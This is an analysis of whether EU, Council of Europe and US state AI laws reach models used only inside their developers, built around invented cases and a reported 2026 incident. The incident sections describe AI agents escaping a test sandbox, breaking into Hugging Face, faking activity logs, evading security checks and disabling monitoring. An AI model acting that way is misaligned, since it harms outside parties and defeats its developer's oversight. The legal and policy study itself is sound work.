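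Pistillo also considers a broad reading of "placing on the market". The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a "business related context". A 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation goes further and includes goods for use in the trader's own business. Since the AI Act also covers supply that is free of charge, he reasons that a company might place a system on the market by supplying it to itself for business purposes. He doubts this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves hardly any difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

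The other two routes depend on where people use the system or its output. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, with no exception for systems they built themselves, so a developer based in the Union can be a deployer of its own system. If an American company runs a research system in the United States and sends the results to colleagues in Europe to work with, those colleagues are using the system's output in the Union.

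These arguments mainly concern AI systems. Pistillo uses Recital 97 to argue that the Act also covers the models inside them. He says that frontier companies mostly use general-purpose models internally, and that a model can do little useful work until someone gives it tools, permissions and an interface. Adding these turns the model into a system, and once staff use that system, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. Only models not built into a system would remain outside the Act, and he expects few of those.

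Models and systems may be harder to tell apart than he allows. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a paper addressed to AI researchers, agrees that adding a component such as a user interface to a model creates a system, but warns that the legal distinction between the two is uncertain. A model run by a script that feeds it documents overnight and stores its answers might count as either. Case A is clearly a system, because its model works through a coding tool and has permission to change files.

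Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them from the Act would leave the most capable technology with the fewest rules, because the Act would still cover a company's smaller in-house tools. He acknowledges in a footnote that this result might fit the Act's design, since some lawyers regard the duties on models as a lighter version of those on systems.

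He also examines the Act's two research exemptions, in Article 2(6) and Article 2(8), and finds that neither excludes all internal use. But he quotes the exemption in Recital 97 only in a footnote and leaves it out of his conclusion that deployment inside a company triggers the Act just as release does. His conclusion is therefore broader than the recital supports. A company that used a model only for inessential work affecting nobody's rights could still claim the exemption, unless the word "always" removes it.

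Andrš considered whether the Act covers models used only inside their developer in September 2026, after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face breach. She thinks the question is especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because this often happens inside the developer. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the breach is reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

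### The argument that duties begin at release

Pistillo sets out and answers the opposing view, that the Act does not cover models used only inside their developer. That view has considerable support in the text. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose AI models it mentions only placing on the market. Article 1(2) makes the same distinction, and courts usually assume that legislators meant something by such a choice. The words "supply" and "market" also suggest at least two parties, and a company that lets only its own engineers use a model has not supplied it to anyone else.

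The *Blue Guide* also supports this side, because it lists products manufactured for one's own use among those not placed on the market, although it notes that some EU laws cover them anyway. The Commission tells readers to interpret its examples for general-purpose models in line with the *Blue Guide*, so a company could cite the guide to challenge those examples.

Recitals also have limited force. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's actual provisions. Pistillo uses this principle to discount Recital 109, which might otherwise widen an exemption for research, so it is fair to apply the same standard to Recital 97. If treating internal use as placing on the market contradicts Article 2(1)(a), Recital 97 cannot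 override the article.

Recital 97 need not contradict Article 3. The article defines placing on the market partly by reference to "use" and includes free supply, so the recital can be read as explaining how that definition applies when a provider uses its own model. The recital's exemption for some internal use supports this reading, because legislators would have had no reason to include it if they thought the duties never applied to internal use.

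Dismissing the recital is also risky for a company, because the exemption appears in no article. A company that argues that one sentence of Recital 97 has no legal force can hardly rely on the next, which contains the exemption. If a court then decided that the definitions cover internal use without the recital, as on Pistillo's broad reading of "commercial activity", the company would owe the duties even when it uses the model only to summarize meetings.

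One duty clearly begins before release, which is another difficulty for this view. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission expects providers to estimate, before the main training run starts, how much computing power they will need, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10²⁵ operations, even though there is no finished model to release. Someone who holds the narrow view can explain this duty for a company that intends to sell its model, but must give up the simple claim that nothing applies until release.

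The Commission's reading seems more likely to prevail in court, mainly because the exemption would otherwise have no purpose. The guidelines do not bind companies or the Court of Justice, which alone can settle the question. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it appears to have issued no later guidance on internal use as of December 2026. A developer that prefers the narrow reading must therefore be ready to defend it against the Commission.

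### Developers based outside the Union

Suppose the firm in Case A is American, 150 of its 3,000 users work in Dublin, and the model runs on servers in Ohio. Pistillo treats the meaning of "in the Union" as unsettled and suggests that giving access to staff in a European office could count as own use there. That fits the ordinary meaning of "use", since the engineers in Dublin are using the model. The firm could reply that the system operates in Ohio and the Dublin office receives only its output.

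The firm's corporate structure might also matter. If the Dublin office is a separate subsidiary, it is a deployer established in the Union, and the American parent has supplied the system to another legal person. That looks much more like ordinary supply than letting its own employees log in. A company with a branch office might therefore have a better argument that the Act does not cover its model than a company with a subsidiary, even though their engineers do the same work with the same model.

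The firm could also block access from Europe. The system would then no longer be in service in the Union, so the step in Recital 97 that connects the system to the model would fail. If colleagues in Dublin still used code the system had written, Article 2(1)(c) might cover the system, but it does not cover models. The Commission could rely on its own example and argue that the model is essential to products on sale in Europe. Its guidelines do not specify where the customers must be, and a court might hesitate to find that a company had placed on the Union market a model that nobody there could use.

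A developer with few European staff could easily avoid the Act this way, but it would be harder for one with a large research office in Paris.

### Duties before release and the Code of Practice

The Act also covers some internal use of models that their developers later sell. The duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which in the Commission's view starts with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. From then on, the provider must continuously assess and reduce systemic risks, including before release.

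The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025, explains how to do this. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and identifies Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show it another way and can expect more questions.

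Several of the Code's measures, as Pistillo quotes them, deal with internal use. Signatories commit to continue a model's development, sale or "use" only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on how the model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report also covers the versions in use and how their safeguards differ, so it could cover a version without the safeguards that customers see. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider.

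These measures would give a regulator much of the information that companies otherwise keep to themselves. But the Code only explains duties that the Act already imposes on providers, whom Article 3(3) defines as those who place a model on the market. Signing the Code does not bring any additional model under the Act. Pistillo warns against confusing what a provider owes before releasing a covered model with whether the Act covers a model that the company will never release.

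Suppose two companies use identical models internally for six months. One then releases its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and the lifecycle duties cover the whole six months. The other keeps its model in-house, and whether it ever had any duties depends on Recital 97. A company that has not decided whether to release its model would be wise to comply from the start, because it cannot wait until after release to carry out an assessment that was due during training.

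The Commission's broad idea of a model may matter more than the recital. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the firm in Case A sold a chatbot based on the same run as its internal coding model, it would have placed that model on the market, and the lifecycle duties would extend to the version its staff use, even though customers never see it. The guidelines also mention distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, as a technique that blurs the boundary between models. They do not state clearly whether the smaller model and its parent count as one model, so it is unclear whether the duties would cover a company's best model if it sold only distilled versions.

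Case A therefore tests internal deployment only if the firm trained its internal model in a separate run and has sold nothing derived from that model.

### The Council of Europe's test for research

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which both the EU and the United States signed in September 2024, sets its scope differently. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems not yet "made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

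The convention refers to availability for use and does not mention a market. A model that 3,000 people already work with is available for use on any ordinary reading, so the firm in Case A could not rely on this exclusion, even if it refused to sell the model. The exclusion would cover a model still in training, unless the developer tested it in a way that could harm people outside the company.

But the convention also applies a rights test to everything else. Article 3(1) covers only activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The word "potential" makes this broader than a test that requires an actual decision about someone, and the inclusion of democracy allows for harm to society as a whole. However, the convention has no equivalent to the alternative test in Recital 97, which covers a model if customers depend on the process it performs.

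The convention also binds states, which may apply its obligations to private companies directly or take other appropriate measures. The firm in Case A would therefore have to do only what its own country chose to require.

### Case A under each reading

The table assumes that some of the firm's staff use the model in the EU and that the firm has sold nothing from the same training run.

| Reading | Does it cover the model in Case A? | Deciding point |
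|---|---|---|
| Duties begin at release | No, although the Act covers the surrounding system | The firm has supplied the model to nobody else |
| Commission guidelines | Probably | Writing product code is an essential process |
| Pistillo | Yes | The model is part of a system that staff use in the Union |
| Strict reading of "always" in Recital 97 | Yes, even for trivial internal tasks | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations |
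| Council of Europe convention | Perhaps, through national law | Potential to interfere with rights, democracy and the rule of law |

On the best reading, the Act covers the model. The developer would then have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Christoph explains that it can demand documents and examine a model directly, including its source code. He adds that the maximum fine is the same as for breaching the high-risk duties. For a firm with $2 billion in revenue, that is 3% of revenue, or $60 million.

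The AI Office's most drastic power is to make a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. This power has less effect in Case A because the firm has nothing on sale to withdraw. An order to reduce the model's risks, for example by limiting what the model may change in the firm's code, would be more useful.

The AI Office can use these powers only if it knows the model exists. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the firm in Case A followed the duty to notify, the AI Office would learn of the model before training began, but a firm that believed its duties start at release would see no reason to notify anyone. The AI Office would then probably hear of the model only from a whistleblower, for whom it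 has opened a reporting tool, or after something had gone wrong.

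## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the unreleased model behind it

In July 2026 the AI Office heard of an unreleased model because of a security breach. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. AI agents running on two of the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified one model as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other, which was more capable, as an internal-only research prototype that it never intended to release. In a technical report a month later, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to the prototype.

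The prototype resembles the model in Case A, but OpenAI's researchers were testing it, whereas the firm in Case A relies on its model for everyday work. This difference affects how EU law treats the prototype.

### The damage and the disclosures

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and got into four accounts on other online services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

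The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
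| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach by an AI agent |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that it never meant to release the prototype |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

By 28 July, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

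Most of what the public knows comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI let two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. But according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. Their report therefore leaves open whether staff should have stopped the evaluation in June.

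Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

### A breach without a decision about anyone

A rights-impact test does not cover the Hugging Face breach, because the direct victim was a company and OpenAI had not used either model to make decisions about anyone. The earlier of the two OMB memos comes closest to covering it, since it includes decisions about a "specific individual or entity" and Hugging Face is an entity. But OpenAI made no decision about Hugging Face, and the memo binds only federal agencies.

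These rules miss the breach mainly because it involved no decision about an individual, and less because the victim was a company. Even a breach that hurt thousands of people would have involved no decision about any of them, as with the blackout in Case B.

Data-breach laws protect individuals in this situation if the intruder reaches their personal data, but they generally put the duty to notify on the hacked company. Hugging Face might have had to warn its users, while OpenAI, whose agents caused the breach, probably would not have.

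### California's definition of a critical safety incident

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require a decision about anyone, and its definition of a reportable incident makes no distinction between released and unreleased models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute lists four kinds:

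- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

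Nobody died or was injured, so the provisions on weights and loss of control do not apply, even though "loss of control" describes the breach fairly well. The statute also lists unsupervised cyberattacks under catastrophic risk, but the breach was too small to qualify, because an attack must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this provision to the breach in July and found every element uncertain. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might have used every available means of solving the task without hiding anything. Evidence of deception has grown since then. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have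 prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports another of their findings, that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies.

Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to satisfy, because a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. The August findings do little to change that assessment.

The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in giving a different reason why OpenAI had no duty to report, namely that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

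The state reached the same conclusion as KQED. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI had connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, so a mandatory report would have been due by 4 August. There is no public sign that OpenAI filed one, but it could have filed a report without outsiders knowing, because the statute, according to the copy in Counsel Stack's legal database, exempts such reports from California's public records law.

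A later disclosure fits the deception provision better. OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is close to subverting the developer's monitoring, though the state would still need to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

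New York and Illinois use the same definition in laws that take effect at the start of 2027, so a similar breach would probably fall outside those laws too. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition makes developers establish too much before they have to report. Developers may learn whether a model deceived anyone, or whether the risk to the public has risen, only after the kind of investigation that a report should prompt. OpenAI seems to accept that California's law is too weak. It has asked for a stronger version, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

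### The dispute over the EU AI Act

In the EU, the argument is mainly about the model's status. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but that does not settle whether it had to. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company may report an incident even if it doubts that the duty applies.

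There is a strong case that OpenAI had no duty to report what the prototype did. The duty applies only to models placed on the market, and OpenAI never sold or released this one. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, also cites the Act's exclusion of pre-release research models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers also rely on the Act's separate exemption for research and testing.

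The testing exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data. The agents did end up in the real world, but an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

The Commission could answer, as Andrš does, that in-house models may still fall under the Act, but the prototype is a weaker example than Case A. Its in-house use would have to be essential to a product or service or affect people's rights, and running it on a hacking test probably meets neither condition. The Commission would have a better argument if the prototype came from the same large pre-training run as a model on sale.

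The case for a duty is much stronger with GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on it took part in the attack, and OpenAI released it in July 2026, so the lifecycle duties would cover it even during testing.

Bastians and Herbosch consider this breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The difference is probably that this breach involved a released model. If the prototype had acted alone, the damage to Hugging Face could have been the same, but any duty to report it would have depended on Recital 97 or on how OpenAI had trained the prototype. Such an attack is easy to imagine, since the prototype carried out most of the one in July.

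Regulators also can do little to check what a developer plans to do with a model. On 21 July OpenAI called the prototype a "pre-release model", but a week later the company said it had never intended to release the prototype. Without a release, OpenAI may have owed no duties for it.

Even if the Act covers one of the models, the breach must also count as a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which requires one of these results:

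- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably caused none of these. Harm to property looks the most plausible, but the agents copied code without destroying it. An engineer at Hugging Face told Forlini that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems was only a simulated run. A breach of data protection duties might count under fundamental rights, but that would again depend on whether the agents had reached anyone's personal data.

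The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. This uncertainty has already affected another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

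In August the AI Office sent its first information requests to OpenAI and, according to Huxiu, to Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

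On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin writes that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, report no outcome and consider it unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to report the breach.

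OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, so the AI Office can question them as providers regardless of a particular prototype's status. A company that has released nothing could argue that it isn't a provider and refuse to answer.

### Computer-crime law and the courts

Computer-crime and civil liability law apply whether or not a model is on sale. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told KQED that a foreign state would probably have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did. But that law requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors cannot charge a model, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff intended an attack on Hugging Face, although they did intend the models to hack targets inside the test. The warnings in May and June might show carelessness, but that would not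 meet the law's requirement of intent.

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have stopped the tests after seeing agents reach the internet weeks earlier. Instead, it has worked with OpenAI on the investigation and joined a programme that gives security teams access to OpenAI's models. Private claims require a victim who wants to sue, and companies in the same industry may prefer to cooperate.

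State officials have been more willing to act. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* lists a letter from 15 state attorneys general on 3 August asking OpenAI to preserve its records, a subpoena from Alabama on 20 August and one from California at the end of September. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI had not released the prototype. Whether it was released makes no difference under the consumer protection and privacy laws that the 15 attorneys general cited, but it could decide the case under the AI Act.

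California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, relying on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the community at large. The press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) refers to OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI puts safeguards in its released models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during experiments and training. The suit therefore directly challenges internal development, which California's frontier law did not enable the state to do after this breach.

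Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money that others lost, give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. The case was less than three weeks old in early December.

Public nuisance is an unpredictable basis for such a case. California's courts accepted it against former makers of lead paint, but in 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected it against opioid manufacturers. Even if Bonta wins, the remedy will come long after the breach, and it will bind only OpenAI.

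The suit also shows how hard it is to get information without a clear duty to report. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is true, California knows roughly how many incidents there were but very little about most of them, even after a formal investigation.

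## US frontier AI laws and how they treat internal use

California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because it defines incidents narrowly. But the law covers the companies that train the largest models, whether or not they release them, without requiring proof that a model has affected an individual. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this design.

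### Training compute and revenue

A company comes under SB 53 by training a model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and other material changes count towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Computing power used to run the finished model does not count. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with the intention of passing the threshold, so the law can apply months before the company has anything to sell.

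Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with companies under common control, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The same two thresholds appear in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

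SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The RAISE Act and the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the main duties in the Illinois act don't start until 2028.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered more companies. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to objections by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

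The duties that specifically concern internal use apply only to large developers, and the revenue threshold for that category can exclude companies that keep their models in-house. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing may have no revenue, however powerful its model. This could easily happen, since Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

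Such a laboratory would still have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. But the civil penalty clauses in the California and New York laws mention only large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

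All three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that more than 50 people will die or suffer serious injury, or that property damage will exceed $1 billion, with a material contribution from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

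- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from information that is already publicly accessible, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

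The words "development" and "use" cover a model that never leaves its developer, and a model could evade control without any customer involved. Some harms from internal models still fall outside the definition. Suppose the model in Case A, the unreleased one that 3,000 staff use, writes a security flaw by mistake, and criminals later use the flaw to shut down a chain of hospitals. The damage might exceed $1 billion, but the model would have done none of the three things on the list. Damage that builds up through many small incidents also falls outside the definition, because the law counts each incident separately.

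### Duties on release and duties on internal use

SB 53 defines "deploying" a frontier model as letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes giving outsiders access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois also excludes access given mainly for research. Before or when it deploys a new model, a developer must publish a transparency report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

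A model that stays in-house therefore never needs a transparency report. Other clauses cover internal use by large developers:

- The developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and the security of unreleased model weights.
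- The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Every three months, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. California also lets a developer replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one of its own choosing, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change. Because the duty is to summarise "any assessment", a developer that has made no assessment since its last summary may have nothing to send.

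None of the three laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper suggest several possible measures, such as how long staff have used a model, how much they use it or how far the company relies on its output. The use in Case A, with 3,000 users, would probably count as extensive by any of these measures. A model that ten researchers use to direct thousands of agents is a harder example, because it has few users but does a lot of work. If a company adds a few users each week, it is also hard to say when use becomes extensive, and the company may never make the decision that the clause concerns.

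Kwon and Casper overstate the problem by describing extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. The word "extensive" appears in only one item of the framework. The item on managing internal risks and the duty to send summaries both refer simply to "internal use", so a company cannot avoid them by limiting its internal use.

Each developer will probably define "extensively" for itself. It must then follow its own definition, because failing to comply with a published framework can lead to a penalty, but the statutes set no minimum. New York could set one by regulation, since its act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions every year, but "extensively" is not one of them, and only the legislature can adopt its recommendations.

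### The three invented cases under state law

The firm in Case A is above both thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer. In California it must publish a framework, review the model's risks before 3,000 people use it, send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It cannot avoid these duties by arguing that the model is not essential to its products, as it could try to do under the EU's AI Act. But it does not have to publish a transparency report, so the public could read about its general approach to internal risk without learning that this model exists.

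New York's act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If the model ran on servers in Ohio and a few engineers used it from an office in Manhattan, the firm might deny that the model was operating in New York. This argument resembles the one about the firm's Dublin office under EU law, and neither law settles the question.

State law covers Case A more clearly than EU law does, but requires less of the firm. The firm chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and no clause requires it to stop using a model whose risk exceeds a certain level. The highest penalty in California is $1 million per violation, compared with a possible $60 million for the same firm under the AI Act.

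Case B, the utility's grid-control software, runs on a small model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so none of these laws covers it. Case C involves the same firm as Case A, and its research agents count as internal use if they run on a frontier model. These laws cover the agents' risks only if the agents could cause one of the three listed kinds of event.

### Three gaps, tested against the statutes

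Kwon and Casper examined the law as it stood in January 2026, before Illinois acted, and identified three gaps in the oversight of internal models: unclear scope, fixed assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information. Unclear scope is the least serious gap in the state laws because they explicitly mention internal use.

Changing systems are a more serious problem. A released model usually has numbered versions because customers need it to behave consistently, but an internal one can change daily. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools throughout February. Each change looks minor, but by March the system can do much more than it could when it was assessed. Copies may also diverge as teams adapt them for different jobs.

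According to Kwon and Casper, the states combine regular reports with triggers that the company defines, since its framework must explain when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". But those disclosures are the transparency reports, which are required only when a model is deployed, so the trigger never applies to a model that nobody outside the company uses. The gap is therefore wider than Kwon and Casper suggest, and the only regular check on such a model is the summary every three months.

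About seven weeks separated OpenAI's first warning signs from the Hugging Face breach, so both could have fallen within the three months between summaries.

The EU's Code of Practice instead links reassessment to events, such as giving a model more tools or more computing power to run on. Kwon and Casper point out that the provider still judges whether a change is material, and could dismiss a series of small changes one at a time. Their criticism is fair, but a developer that connects its model to the training pipeline would find it hard to call that change immaterial. An annual or quarterly deadline does not trigger reassessment when such a change occurs.

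Their case is strong on information. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law gives officials a way to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains the theory behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. For internal models, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

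Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge. A rival could learn a good deal from a detailed account of how an unreleased model works. But banks, nuclear plants and drug companies also have secrets, and their regulators inspect the evidence in confidence.

### The circularity argument

Kwon and Casper describe a problem with the order in which regulators work. Normally, an official establishes that a law covers a company, demands information, checks whether the company complies and then penalises any violation. To establish that the law covers a developer of internal AI, the official needs to know how much computing power the developer used, what its model can do and how its staff use the model. But the official has no power to demand this information until the developer is known to be covered.

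Kwon and Casper's main example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that lets officials request a developer's code and model weights but does not ban non-compliant internal use. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, the day California enacted SB 53. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful system internally for years while breaching its duties under the bill. Officials would find out only if someone reported the company or the company eventually released the system.

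The argument applies best to companies that nobody has heard of, and there may be few of those. Training above 10²⁶ operations takes many specialised chips, a lot of electricity and staff whom competitors try to hire. A company that does this and also earns more than $500 million is hard to overlook. Officials could write to every plausible candidate, and a company that received a request would have to comply, deny that the law covered it or lie.

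A company close to the threshold is a better example, because outsiders can only estimate how much computing power it has used. Even for SB 53, which had been in effect for more than ten months, the implementation questions that Singer and colleagues discuss include which companies should be subject to the law.

The circularity is also much stronger for models than for companies. In early July 2026, it was public knowledge that OpenAI trained frontier models, but hardly anyone outside the company knew about the prototype that would break into Hugging Face a few days later. An official with full power to demand documents would not have known to ask for that model's test results, though a request for a list of all internal models might have revealed it.

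### Registration, whistleblowers and audits

The states have adopted three partial remedies, and only Illinois has all of them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of large developers | No | From 2027, renewed every two years | From 2027, renewed every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
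| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York requires large frontier developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's code, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It identifies which companies are covered but does not list their models, which matter more for internal use.

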